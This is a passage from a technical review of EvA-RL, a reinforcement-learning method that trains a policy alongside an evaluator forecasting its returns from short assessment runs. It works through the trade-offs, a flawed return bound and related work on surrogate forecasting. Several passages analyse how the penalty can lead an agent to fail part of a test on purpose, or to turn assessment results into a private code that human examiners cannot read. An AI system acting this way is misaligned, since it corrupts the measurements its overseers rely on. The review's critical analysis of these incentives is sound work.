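The first factor is positive, so $e_2$ can't be larger than $e_1$. The first inequality rearranges to $J_1 - J_2 \ge \beta_1 (e_1 - e_2)$. The right-hand side is zero or positive, so $J_2$ can't be larger than $J_1$. Raising the coefficient can therefore lower the best policy's error and return, but it can't raise either.

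An example with three policies shows how the choice between them changes with $\beta$. Policy A has a return of 10 and an error of 4, policy B has 9 and 1, and policy C has 7 and 0. The table gives their scores at four values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | A: $10 - 4\beta$ | B: $9 - \beta$ | C: $7$ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 0.2 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 7 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 | B |
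| 3 | −2 | 6 | 7 | C |

Moving from A to B lowers return by 1 point and squared error by 3 units, so it is worthwhile once $\beta$ exceeds 1/3. Moving from B to C lowers return by 2 points and squared error by only 1 unit, so it is worthwhile once $\beta$ exceeds 2. Changing $\beta$ between these two values has no effect. Someone tuning $\beta$ in practice may see no change over wide ranges, then a sudden drop in return.

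Some reasonable policies don't score highest at any value of $\beta$. Suppose a policy D has a return of 8 and an error of 0.6. It has a smaller error than B and a higher return than C, and an engineer who can accept an error of at most 0.6 should choose it. But B scores higher than D whenever $\beta$ is below 2.5, and C scores higher than D whenever $\beta$ is above 5/3. Every value of $\beta$ falls in at least one of these ranges, so no setting selects D.

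The proof does not depend on reinforcement learning and would hold for any set of options that each have two numbers attached. It requires the same evaluator at both coefficients, which co-learning does not provide because it keeps updating the evaluator. It also requires training to find the best policy for each coefficient. Gradient methods usually find a good policy rather than the best one, so individual training runs can deviate from the pattern.

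Deshmukh and colleagues checked the pattern on small random problems with five states, two actions per state and a discount factor of 0.9. All five states were equally likely as start states, two formed the assessment environment, and a fixed table of similarities between states determined the forecasts. In each trial, they drew random transition probabilities and rewards, then trained a policy with the chosen coefficient $\beta$. Averaged over 1,000 trials for each value of $\beta$, the return and the squared error fell steadily as $\beta$ rose, and the squared gap between the expected return and its forecast also fell.

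The proof already covers the exact optimum, so the experiment mainly shows that training gets close enough to it for the pattern to appear in averages. An average over 1,000 trials can hide exceptions, and a five-state problem is far easier to optimise than a driving task. However, a frozen evaluator produced the same pattern in the arcade games.

### Forecasting by weighted average

The proof shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. To get at the size, Deshmukh and colleagues analyse an evaluator simple enough for algebra, a linear transformer. This is a stripped-down version of the network behind language models, and here its forecast is just a weighted average of the values of the $k$ assessed states $s_1, \dots, s_k$:

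$$\hat V^\pi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\, V^\pi(s_i), \qquad w_i(s) = \frac{f(s, s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(s, s_j)} .$$

The function $f(s, s_i)$ returns a positive number that measures how similar two states are. The evaluator computes this number by multiplying descriptions of the two states, which it learned beforehand from other policies.

Suppose an agent is assessed on an empty road, where its value is 10, and at a busy junction, where its value is 4. If the evaluator treats a quiet roundabout as three times as similar to the empty road as to the junction, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the forecast for the roundabout is (3/4 × 10) + (1/4 × 4) = 8.5.

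The analysis computes this average from the full deployment values of the assessed states, but a real assessment run yields only the return over its few steps. The analysis therefore leaves out the problem of forecasting a long return from a short run, and covers only forecasting the values of some states from those of others.

Even with that help, a weighted average can only produce forecasts between the lowest and highest assessed values. The lowest assessed value here is 4, so the forecast for an icy bridge will be at least 4 even if the agent's value there is −50. If the start states include no dangerous situations, the evaluator's forecasts for such situations will be too optimistic.

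It also follows, though the paper does not draw this conclusion, that this evaluator is exactly right only about policies with the same value in every possible start state. Each state's forecast is an average of the values of all the assessed states, each with some positive weight. For the assessed state with the highest value, this average can equal the true value only if all the assessed values are equal. Every forecast is then that same number, so the error is zero only if every other state's true value matches it.

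A very large $\beta$ therefore pushes training towards an agent that does equally well from every start state, if such a policy exists. A driving agent, for example, could learn to drive worse on easy roads until its return there is no higher than on hard ones.

### The claimed limit on return

Deshmukh and colleagues also consider a version of the objective that sets a strict limit on error instead of penalising each unit of it. The policy must maximise its return subject to $e(\pi) \le \varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable typical error. They then look for a formula that gives the highest return possible under a given limit.

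Searching over policies is hard, so the paper relaxes the problem. A policy's values must satisfy the Bellman equation, but the relaxed problem drops this requirement and allows any list of numbers $v$, one for each state. The paper correctly concludes that no real policy can have a higher return than the relaxed maximum, since the values of every real policy are among these lists.

In matrix form, let $W$ contain the evaluator's weights, with one row per state, and let $D$ have the start-state probabilities on its diagonal. The list of forecasts is $Wv$, the list of errors is $(I - W)v$, and the mean squared error is

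$$e = v^\top Q\, v, \qquad Q = (I - W)^\top D\, (I - W).$$

The expected return is $d_0^\top v$. The relaxed problem is then to maximise a linear function under a convex quadratic constraint, which is normally an easy kind of problem. The claimed bound on return is

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon \sqrt{ d_0^\top Q^{\dagger} d_0 } ,$$

where $Q^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $Q$, a substitute for the inverse that exists even for matrices that have no inverse.

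Replacing the list with a single number shows where the formula comes from. If $d$ and $q$ are positive, the maximum of $d v$ subject to $q v^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ is $\varepsilon d / \sqrt{q}$, reached at $v = \varepsilon / \sqrt{q}$. But if $q$ is zero, the constraint places no limit on $v$, so $d v$ can grow without bound. The formula would wrongly give a maximum of 0, because the pseudo-inverse of zero is zero.

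The same thing happens with the linear evaluator, though the following check is not in the paper. Adding 100 to every value raises the return by 100. It also raises every forecast by 100, because the evaluator's weights for each state sum to one, so the errors don't change. The same holds for any larger number, so the relaxed problem has no maximum for any error limit, and the formula can't be an upper bound.

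Two states are enough for a counterexample. Let them be equally likely start states, and let the evaluator assess the first and use its value as the forecast for both. The matrices are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This $Q$ is its own pseudo-inverse. With $d_0 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, both entries of $Q^\dagger d_0$ are zero, so the formula's bound is 0 for every $\varepsilon$.

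If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, from either state, and the discount factor is 0.9, its value in both states is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. The forecast for the second state is also 10, so the error is zero and the policy satisfies every error limit. The policy's return is 10, but the formula's upper bound is 0.

The formula gives 0 for any number of states, not just two, whenever all start states are equally likely. In that case, $d_0$ is a multiple of a vector of ones. Multiplying $Q$ by such a vector gives zero, because a policy with equal values in every state has no forecasting error, and the pseudo-inverse has the same property. All of the random five-state problems had equally likely start states, so the formula would give a bound of 0 in every trial, whatever the rewards were.

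With unequal probabilities, the bound is usually positive but still wrong. If the assessed state in the example has a probability of 75% and the other 25%, the formula gives $\varepsilon / 2$, but the return is still 10 with no error.

### Which results survive

Two other results depend on the relaxed problem having a solution. The first is an equivalence theorem. Every solution under an error limit $\varepsilon$ also solves the relaxed problem with a penalty, for $\beta = J/(2\varepsilon^2)$, and every solution with a penalty also solves the problem with a suitable limit. Neither relaxed problem has a solution for this evaluator, because adding a constant improves every candidate in both, so the theorem is only vacuously true.

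Deshmukh and colleagues' second result is that the relaxed problem with a penalty has infinitely many solutions. The gradient is zero at a maximum, which gives $2\beta Q v = d_0$. They argue that infinitely many lists $v$ satisfy this equation because $Q$ is positive semidefinite ($v^\top Q v$ is never negative).

That property does not guarantee a solution. *3.3 Study of unconstrained quadratic programs*, a set of lecture notes, explains that when a positive semidefinite matrix $Q$ has no inverse, there are infinitely many solutions if the linear term, here $d_0$, equals $Qv$ for some $v$, and none otherwise. Here there are none, because the entries of $Qv$ always sum to zero, while the entries of $d_0$ are probabilities that sum to one.

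For real policies, half of the equivalence holds. The policy that training with a penalty aims for, the one with the highest score $J - \beta e$, is also the best one under an error limit equal to its own error. Any policy with a higher return and no more error would have a higher score, which is impossible. The reverse can fail. For example, policy D is the best choice under an error limit of 0.6, but no value of $\beta$ gives it the highest score.

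The trade-off result still holds, because its proof compares two policies directly and uses neither the relaxed problem nor the linear evaluator. The proof requires a best policy to exist at each coefficient, which is always true for real policies with finitely many states and actions. Rewards then have a maximum $r_{\max}$, and no value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the value of every state cannot keep rising by 100.

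Adding this ceiling to the relaxed problem gives a valid but uninformative bound. A list with every value at the ceiling has no forecasting error, so the relaxed maximum equals the ceiling for every $\varepsilon$. Requiring accurate forecasts from a weighted average therefore doesn't in itself reduce return. Any reduction comes from the environment, which may not allow a policy to have similar values in all the start states.

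In the earlier example with two equally likely start states, let the assessed state be an empty road and the other a busy road. The agent can reach any value up to 10 on the empty road and up to 4 on the busy road, and it can choose the two values independently. Training for return alone gives values of 10 and 4, with an expected return of 7 and a mean squared error of 18.

The busy road is already at its limit, so the agent can reduce the error only by doing worse on the empty road. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best value on the empty road is 9, which lowers the return to 6.5 and the error to 12.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best value is 5, the return is 4.5 and the error is 0.5. Zero error requires a value of 4 on both roads, which lowers the return by a total of 3 points.

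The loss in this example comes as much from the evaluator as from the environment. An evaluator that had learned to subtract 6 points for a busy road would forecast both values correctly for the original policy, and the agent would gain nothing by driving badly on the empty road. Co-learning updates the evaluator during training, which is one way to look for such a correction.

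## Training the policy and its evaluator side by side

An evaluator must learn a correction such as "subtract 6 points for a busy road" from the returns of the agent it will forecast, and that agent keeps changing during training. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore update the two networks in turn. In each cycle, they first fit the evaluator to the results of recent policies, then run the current policy and update it against the evaluator's forecasts.

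### The training cycle

Both networks start with random weights, so the evaluator's first forecasts are meaningless, and penalising the policy for missing them would train it to match arbitrary numbers. Training therefore begins with a warm-up phase without the penalty. In the experiments, A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, trains the policy for return alone during this phase.

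During warm-up, the algorithm also fills a buffer. Each entry contains a deployment start state $s$, the return $G$ of one run from that state, and the returns $G_1, \dots, G_k$ of the same policy's assessment runs. The buffer keeps results only from a fixed number of the most recent policies. It must cover more than one policy because the evaluator can learn what an assessment result means only by comparing policies whose results differ. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the buffer as a source of diverse behaviour. Successive policies are usually much alike, so the buffer's diversity depends on how many policies it holds. An evaluator trained on near-identical policies could ignore the assessment runs.

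After the warm-up, each cycle updates the evaluator's weights $\phi$ by regression on the buffer $B$:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{B}\Big[ \big( G - \hat V_\phi(s; G_1, \dots, G_k) \big)^2 \Big].$$

The algorithm takes only a few gradient steps towards this minimum before moving on. It then runs the current policy in both environments and adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, G - \beta \big( G - \hat V_\phi(s; G_1, \dots, G_k) \big)^2 \Big],$$

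leaving $\phi$ unchanged. The new results go into the buffer and the cycle starts again. At this point the evaluator has trained only on earlier policies, so it is always forecasting for a policy it has not seen, though one that differs from its predecessor by a single update.

If each policy update needs one assessment run per start state, assessment adds less than 1% to the number of environment steps. In the arcade games, five runs of 10 steps make 50 steps, while each update uses 6,400 steps in the deployment environment. For the simulated robots, the figures are 125 and 20,480.

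EvA-RL needs deployment returns throughout training, and these take the most resources to collect. It can therefore avoid the need for long runs when evaluating the finished agent, but not while the agent is learning. Training requires either the deployment environment itself or a simulator accurate enough to replace it.

The paper also doesn't explain how the robot experiments obtained these full returns for a single version of the policy. Each of 2,048 copies of the simulator advances by 10 steps between updates, but a full run lasts 1,000 steps, so it would span 100 updates and therefore 100 versions of the policy. Separate full-length runs would add far more interaction than the assessment does. Filling in the missing rewards with a learned value estimate would need less interaction, but the evaluator would then partly be learning to copy another network's estimates.

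### Inside the evaluator

The evaluator is a transformer that forecasts the value of a deployment state, called the query state. Its inputs are the query state, the assessed start states, and the returns from those start states, so five assessed states give 11 items. The network converts each item into a token, which is a list of 16 numbers. Four layers of self-attention then let every token take in information from the others, and the network outputs its forecast as a single number. The network is tiny by current standards, with about 6,800 weights in those four layers under the settings the paper lists.

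Self-attention treats its tokens as an unordered set, so programmers usually add a positional embedding, a learned list of numbers for each position. In the paper's printed code, each of the five start states gets its own embedding, but the five returns and the query state all share a sixth. Nothing in the printed code connects a return to the start state it came from.

A transformer that reads its forecast off the query's token will then give the same forecast if two returns are swapped. An agent that scores 10 on an empty road and 4 at a busy junction gets the same forecasts as one that scores 4 on the road and 10 at the junction. This network therefore cannot compute the weighted average from the earlier analysis, which gave the empty road a weight of 3/4 and the junction 1/4.

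The start states can't make up for this because they stay the same throughout training and contain no information about the policy. The evaluator therefore learns about a policy only from five unlabelled returns. That may be enough in some tasks. For example, if the empty road always gives the highest return, the network can treat the largest number as the empty road's. A simple fix would be to give each return the embedding of its own start state or to merge the two into one token. The code behind the experiments may already do something similar.

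### The two paths of the policy gradient

Changing the policy's weights changes the deployment return. It also changes the assessment returns, and therefore the forecast. The gradient has to account for both effects.

Once a run has happened, its return is a fixed number. Adjusting $\theta$ only changes how probable the run was. Let $u$ be the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the steps of the deployment run, and $u_i$ the same sum for assessment run $i$. The rule that gives the ordinary policy gradient then gives

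$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \big( G - \beta (G - \hat V)^2 \big)\, u \Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ (G - \hat V)^2 \,(u_1 + \dots + u_k) \Big].$$

The part with $u$ makes the actions in a deployment run more probable if the return is high after subtracting the penalty. The part with $u_1, \dots, u_k$ makes the actions in the assessment runs less probable, in proportion to the squared error of the forecast they led to. The return $G$ on its own drops out of this part because the assessment runs don't affect it.

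Deshmukh and colleagues stress the assessment path because it gives the policy a direct incentive to behave informatively when assessed. But the pseudo-code in an earlier version of the paper averages only over start states and deployment runs, so a program that followed it literally could omit this path. The policy would then still learn to match its forecasts in deployment, but would have no incentive to change its assessment behaviour to improve them.

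### A penalty on luck

The objective that the theory analyses penalises the gap between the forecast and the state value $V$, which is an average over all possible runs. The training algorithm compares the forecast to the return of a single run. These penalties are not the same. For a given forecast,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ (G - \hat V)^2 \big] = (V - \hat V)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G).$$

The extra term is the variance of the return. An agent pays for it even if every forecast equals the true state value.

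This makes no difference to the evaluator's regression, because the variance doesn't depend on $\phi$ and so the same forecasts minimise both sides. But the variance does depend on the policy, so in the policy update the penalty discourages risk as well as forecasting error. The paper doesn't discuss this.

The driving agent loses 200 points in a collision on one run in a hundred, so collisions lower its expected return by 2 points and contribute a variance of $200^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 396$. With $\beta = 0.01$, this variance lowers the training objective by almost 4 more points. Training thus discourages collisions about three times as strongly as the return alone would, which many engineers would welcome.

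But the variance penalty applies to rare good luck too. If a manoeuvre earned 200 extra points on one run in a hundred, it would raise the expected return by 2 points, but the penalty would subtract almost 4, so the agent would do better to avoid it. The penalty also applies to randomness in the agent's own choice of actions, so it favours policies that act more predictably. Lower variance would make any agent easier to measure, with or without EvA-RL.

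Running the policy twice from the same start state would remove the variance term. If the two independent runs have returns $G$ and $G'$, then for a given forecast

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ (G - \hat V)(G' - \hat V) \big] = (V - \hat V)^2 ,$$

because luck in one run is unrelated to luck in the other. This takes twice as many runs per start state and a simulator that can return to the same state. Individual products can be negative, so the estimate may also be noisier.

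The gradient formula in the paper leaves open how much variance the method really penalises. It applies the chain rule to the square, which gives the penalty's contribution as

$$-2\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ (G - \hat V)\big( \nabla_\theta G - \nabla_\theta \hat V \big) \Big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \hat V = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial G_i}\, \nabla_\theta G_i .$$

The chain rule would be correct if each return were a smooth function of the weights, as an expected return is. But $\nabla_\theta G$ needs an interpretation when $G$ is the return of one sampled run. An earlier version of the paper describes it as the policy gradient computed from the deployment run, which suggests $G\,u$. It could also be $(G - b)\,u$, where the baseline $b$ is an estimate of the state value that A2C subtracts to reduce noise.

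These choices agree on average in an ordinary policy gradient, but not here, because the formula multiplies $\nabla_\theta G$ by another expression that contains $G$. The average of $G^2 u$ is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[G^2] = V^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G)$, and the average of $G u$ is the gradient of $V$. For a fixed forecast, we can use these averages to work out what each choice penalises.

| Source of $\nabla_\theta G$ | Quantity penalised |
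|---|---|
| The same run, no baseline | $(V - \hat V)^2 + V^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$ |
| The same run, with $V$ as the baseline | $(V - \hat V)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$ |
| A second, independent run | $(V - \hat V)^2$ |

The exact gradient of the sampled objective counts the variance once. With no baseline, the formula would penalise high values themselves. In that case, with $\beta = 0.01$, accurate forecasts and no randomness, the agent would have no incentive to improve once its value reached 50. A2C normally uses a baseline, so the reading that counts the variance twice is more likely, though the formula alone isn't enough to confirm it.

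### What the penalty rewards

Exceeding a fixed forecast by more than $1/(2\beta)$ brings no further benefit. This limit applies to the state value in the theoretical objective, but to each run separately when runs are sampled. The table shows a run's score after the penalty, relative to a run that matches its forecast exactly.

| Return minus forecast | Score at $\beta = 0.01$ | Score at $\beta = 0.1$ |
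|---|---|---|
| −50 | −75 | −300 |
| −5 | −5.25 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | +4.75 | +2.5 |
| +10 | +9 | 0 |
| +50 | +25 | −200 |
| +100 | 0 | −900 |

With $\beta = 0.01$, a run that beats its forecast by 100 points scores no better than one that matches its forecast. With $\beta = 0.1$, a run 50 points above its forecast scores far worse than a run 5 points below its forecast, so training would make the better driving less likely.

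The agent can also reduce the penalty by changing the forecast. Leaving randomness aside, a small change in the policy changes a state's contribution to the objective by

$$\big( 1 - 2\beta (V - \hat V) \big)\, \Delta V \;+\; 2\beta (V - \hat V)\, \Delta \hat V ,$$

where $\Delta V$ and $\Delta \hat V$ are the resulting changes in the value and the forecast. When the forecast is too high, $V - \hat V$ is negative and lowering the forecast pays.

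Suppose the forecast for some start state is 60, the true value is 35, and $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty is 6.25 points. If the agent drives worse in assessment, so that the forecast falls to 50, the penalty falls to 2.25 and the objective rises by 4. Raising the true value by 10 points would have raised the objective by 14, so improving is better whenever the agent can find a way to do it. If it can't, training favours failing part of the test, as long as this lowers the deployment return by less than 4 points.

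How much deployment return the policy loses depends on how the assessment is set up. In the experiments, the assessment start states came from runs of an ordinary A2C policy, in an environment with the same rules as deployment. The agent is likely to meet similar states in deployment, and a policy that drives badly in them during assessment will also drive badly in them during deployment. If the assessment took place in a separate simulator whose images looked different, the policy could learn to do worse only in the simulator, without reducing its deployment return.

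When the forecast is too low, the same formula favours doing better in assessment, perhaps by specialising in the test streets. Either change makes the forecast more accurate, which is the method's purpose. But an assessment return then no longer shows how well the agent can drive on those streets, and could badly mislead an engineer who reads it that way.

In principle, assessment returns could become a private code between the policy and its evaluator. Suppose losing 2 points on the first test street were correlated with poor results on motorways. The evaluator could learn this connection, and the policy gradient would strengthen it. Only the evaluator trained alongside this policy could then forecast accurately from the lost points. A new evaluator or a human examiner would see a slightly clumsy driver on one street and learn nothing about motorways. The experiments measure returns and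 forecasting errors, which could be the same with or without such a code.

### Whether co-learning removes the trade-off

With a fixed evaluator, raising $\beta$ can lower the best policy's return and error but can't raise either. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that co-learning eases this trade-off because part of the reduction in error comes from the evaluator instead of the policy. The two-road example shows how this can happen.

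The agent could reach a value of 10 on the empty road, which the evaluator assesses, and 4 on the busy one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and an evaluator that gave both roads the same forecast, the agent's best choice was to lower its value on the empty road to 5. Suppose the evaluator now learns a correction $c$, starting from zero, which it subtracts from its forecast for the busy road. The agent's best choice for a given $c$ is then a value of $5 + c$ on the empty road, up to the maximum of 10.

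After the first policy update, the value on the empty road is 5, one point above the busy road, so the evaluator learns $c = 1$. The policy can then raise the value to 6, the evaluator learns $c = 2$, and so on. The sixth policy update brings the value back to 10, and the next evaluator update sets $c$ to 6. The agent then has its full return of 7, and the forecasts are exact. If each update finds its exact optimum, as here, the penalty only slows the agent's improvement on the empty road to 1 point per cycle. A frozen evaluator would have kept the empty-road value at 5 permanently, with a return of 4.5.

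In general, though, the trade-off result extends to co-learning. The earlier proof compares the returns and errors of two options, and each option can be a policy paired with an evaluator. If training finds the best pair for each $\beta$, raising $\beta$ still can't increase either the return or the error. This extension is not in the paper, which states the result only for a fixed evaluator.

Being able to adjust the evaluator guarantees that the best score $J - \beta e$ is at least as high as with a fixed one. It also guarantees at least as high a return under any given limit on error, since every policy that met the limit before can still meet it. But at a given $\beta$, the return can be lower. In the earlier example, policy A had a return of 10 and an error of 4, and policy B had a return of 9 and an error of 1. At $\beta = 0.3$, A is chosen because it scores 8.8 and B scores 8.7. If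 adjusting the evaluator removes B's error but leaves A's unchanged, B scores 9 and is chosen instead, so the return is a point lower than with the fixed evaluator.

The trade-off disappears if some policy with the highest possible return also has the smallest forecast error of any policy, because that policy is then best at every $\beta$. This holds, for example, when a highest-return policy can be forecast without error. If no highest-return policy has the smallest error, a large enough $\beta$ will favour some policy with a lower return and a smaller error.

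A flexible enough evaluator could meet this condition trivially by memorising the final policy's state values and ignoring the assessment runs. Perfect forecasts are harder if the evaluator is small or the query state leaves out something important. If an icy road and a dry one are equally likely and produce the same sensor readings, and the agent's values there are 4 and 10, the best single forecast is 7, with a mean squared error of 9. Only a change in the policy can reduce this error further, for instance driving worse on the dry road.

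No evaluator can remove the variance term that comes from using single runs. Even with perfect forecasts, the algorithm gives up expected return to make returns steadier, so the agent that could earn an occasional bonus of 200 points will avoid it.

The variance term can also stop the alternating updates from reaching the best pair. Suppose an agent earns 10 points from some start state without overtaking and 30 points if it overtakes. It doesn't overtake yet, so the forecast is 10, and no chance to overtake comes up in the assessment runs. With $\beta = 0.1$, a run with overtaking would score $30 - 0.1 \times 20^2 = -10$ after the penalty, compared to 10 for a run without. The policy update therefore makes overtaking less likely, which leaves the evaluator almost no such runs to learn from, and the forecast stays at 10. The best pair, an agent that always overtakes and a forecast of 30,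 would score 30.

Penalising the squared error of the expected value instead would let the agent learn to overtake in stages. It could first overtake on a quarter of its runs, for a value of 15, which is 5 points above the forecast. As the evaluator's forecast rose to match, the agent could move to half, then three quarters, then all of its runs. When the penalty applies to single runs, training encourages overtaking only if the forecast is already above 15, meaning that the agent already overtakes on more than a quarter of its runs. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on what the agent learns during the warm-up, before the penalty applies.

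Deshmukh and colleagues tested co-learning in the arcade games. They first trained an evaluator on all the policies from an ordinary A2C run of 10 million steps, then used it to train new policies from scratch. When they froze the evaluator, a higher $\beta$ gave lower errors and lower returns. When they kept training it at a small learning rate, returns improved and errors stayed low.

In the learning curves from an earlier version of the paper, co-learned evaluators had errors close to zero, and raising $\beta$ lowered the return but barely improved accuracy. A penalty that mostly falls on variance would produce this pattern, because the evaluator would already have removed most of the forecasting error and the policy would be giving up return for steadier runs. Slower learning under a larger penalty could also produce it. Training the same agents with two independent runs per start state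 would help distinguish these explanations.

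## When short runs can forecast long returns

EvA-RL's assessment runs last 10 steps in the arcade games and 25 for the simulated robots, while the deployment runs last 200 and 1,000 steps. Most of the return the evaluator forecasts therefore comes after the assessment ends. The evaluator has to infer that part from regularities in the returns of earlier policies, which may not hold.

### How much of the return a short run contains

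If the reward is the same at every step and the run never ends, the first $n$ steps contribute a share $1 - \gamma^n$ of the discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 10% for 10 steps and 22% for 25 steps. Reaching half takes 69 steps, and reaching 90% takes 230. Ten steps contribute 65% of the return with $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 1% with $\gamma = 0.999$.

Rewards in real tasks are rarely constant. A delivery robot that is rewarded only on arrival may earn nothing during a short evaluation run, however well it drives.

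Two policies can behave identically throughout the assessment and still have very different values. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step as long as it makes progress, and every test street leads to a motorway after 50 steps. Two cars drive identically in town, but the first continues along the motorway while the second stops permanently at the slip road. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their values are 100 and 39.5, but both score 25 in every 25-step assessment run. An evaluator has to give both the same forecast. If it has trained on equal numbers of each kind, its best forecast is about 70, which is 30 points too low for the first car and 30 too high for the second.

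A 60-step assessment run would reveal the difference between the cars, and so would a 10-step run that starts on the slip road. If two policies respond only to the current state and behave the same way throughout an assessment, they can differ only in states that the assessment didn't reach. Starting from a well-chosen state can therefore reveal the difference without a much longer run. This doesn't hold for policies with memory or a step counter, because they can behave differently in the same state later on.

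Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, give a similar example, in which two policies pass through the same states until the last step and then earn 100 and 0. They conclude that the problem has no general solution without an assumption about what happens after the short run. Their own method forecasts the value of a new policy from its first $h$ steps, using full-length records of an older policy. It assumes "soft surrogacy":

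$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[ \sum_{t \ge h} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h} \Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[ \sum_{t \ge h} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h} \Big],$$

where $\tau_{0:h}$ is the record of states and rewards up to step $h$. In words, once the first $h$ steps are known, the two policies have the same expected future rewards.

Short runs can plausibly forecast long returns for some medical treatments. Suppose an old drug helps 50% of patients within five days and a new one helps 70%, and patients who have improved by then have the same prospects on either drug if they keep taking it. Five days of data on the new drug would then be enough to forecast its long-term results. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, Nam and colleagues forecast policy values from the first 10% of the full horizon with smaller errors than existing methods, even though the assumption of equal prospects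 did not hold exactly.

Much of a treatment's later effect works through the patient's condition on day five, but a car's position after 25 steps in town contains no information about how it will behave on a motorway. EvA-RL's penalty is meant to create this missing connection, but it acts only on forecast errors that occur during training. If the training runs never reach a motorway, the forecasts for both cars can be accurate until deployment.

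### Five assumptions behind a forecast

**The policy can act in both environments.** For this, Deshmukh and colleagues require that every action in the assessment environment also exist in deployment, and that the states of both environments translate into a common set of features that the policy takes as input. The condition on actions still allows a test course where cars can't reverse. If the policy chooses to reverse there, the programmers have to decide what happens, and the assessment doesn't test how the car reverses.

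A policy can also behave very differently on inputs that share the same format. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested Octo-Base, a robot policy that takes camera images as input. It succeeded in 0% of simulated trials with the simulator's original arm texture and in 29.3% with a texture closer to the real arm's. The policy could run with either texture, but the results with the original one would have been useless for forecasting.

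**The start states bring out behaviour that matters later.** In the arcade game Freeway, the agent moves a chicken across a busy road. Deshmukh and colleagues show one start state where the road is momentarily clear. An agent that always walks forward would do as well there as one that waits for gaps in the traffic, although waiting may matter more for the full game.

**The relation between assessment and deployment still holds.** Economists make a similar assumption when they use short-term measurements, called surrogates, to forecast the long-term effect of a policy or product change. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls this assumption comparability. It requires people with the same short-term results and background to have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the old data and the new. For a driving agent, a change of season can break this assumption. The agent gets the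 same assessment return on a dry test street in January as in July, but in January the motorway it drives on afterwards may be icy.

The relation between short and long returns can also fail to hold for a new kind of policy. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) describes exercise reminders that make people more active at first but may later lead them to exercise less or drop out. An evaluator trained on gentler programmes, where early gains lasted, would overestimate their long-term value. In EvA-RL, the evaluator learns from the policies of one training run, so its forecasts may not be accurate even for an agent retrained from scratch.

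*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2023) tested such forecasts at Netflix, using 14 days of experimental data to predict effects on day 63. The forecasts led to the same statistical conclusions as direct measurement about 95% of the time, but they identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day measurements showed to be worth launching. If most changes have no clear effect, a forecast of "no effect" is usually right, so overall agreement can be high even when the forecasts miss many successes.

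**The policy stays frozen after the assessment.** Even a small update can make a policy fail. In the earlier lane-keeping example, raising the steering correction from 1.9 to 2.1 sent the car off the road. Switching off the random exploration that the agent used in assessment also changes the policy.

Returns are harder to forecast for an agent that keeps learning in deployment. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) shows a learning curve in which the agent's return rises and then deteriorates with further training. An engineer working in a simulator can save the best version of the agent. But if the agent is evaluated at its peak and then keeps learning in deployment, the forecast will be too high.

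**Deployment returns were available to train the evaluator.** No one has long-run returns for a planetary rover that hasn't landed yet. Its developers could train the evaluator on returns from a detailed simulator, but it would then forecast returns on the simulated planet, and any difference from the real planet would add to the forecast error.

Long-run records of earlier policies can sometimes make up for having only a short run of a new one. For example, schools may have full-year results for older versions of their tutoring software. The short-long method of Nam and colleagues combines such records with only a few weeks of data on the new version to forecast its full-year results. The new version can take actions that no earlier version took, provided the old records cover the situations it leads to in those first weeks.

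### Choosing the start states

The EvA-RL experiments sample start states from an ordinary A2C agent's runs, which ensures that a reasonable agent can reach them. But Deshmukh and colleagues describe this choice as heuristic, and random sampling favours common situations. If 1% of the states the A2C agent visits involve icy roads, five independent draws will include an icy road only about 5% of the time.

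Experts can deliberately include a difficult condition, such as an icy road, and that choice can determine whether the assessment is informative. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot policy that puts objects into a box. They paired each real trial with simulated trials of the same object in nearly the same position. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59 with four starting positions, but about −0.05 without the fourth. That position was harder than the others in both settings, and this difference accounted for most of the agreement. The simulator could not predict the smaller variations among the three easier positions.

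Start states for comparing policies need to produce a similar spread of results. If every policy passes or every policy fails from a given start state, the returns are all alike and the evaluator learns nothing from them. The most useful start states are hard enough to separate good policies from bad ones.

An algorithm could learn which states these are, but it usually couldn't use gradient descent, the method used to learn probing states, because the result of a run also depends on the environment, which is rarely differentiable. A simpler algorithm would run policies with known returns from many candidate start states, then keep the set of five that gives the most accurate forecasts for other policies. It would have to judge the five together, since the five best individual predictors might all measure the same skill. Testing 100 policies from 1,000 candidates in 25-step runs would take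 2.5 million steps, which is a lot to add to the roughly 10 million steps of training.

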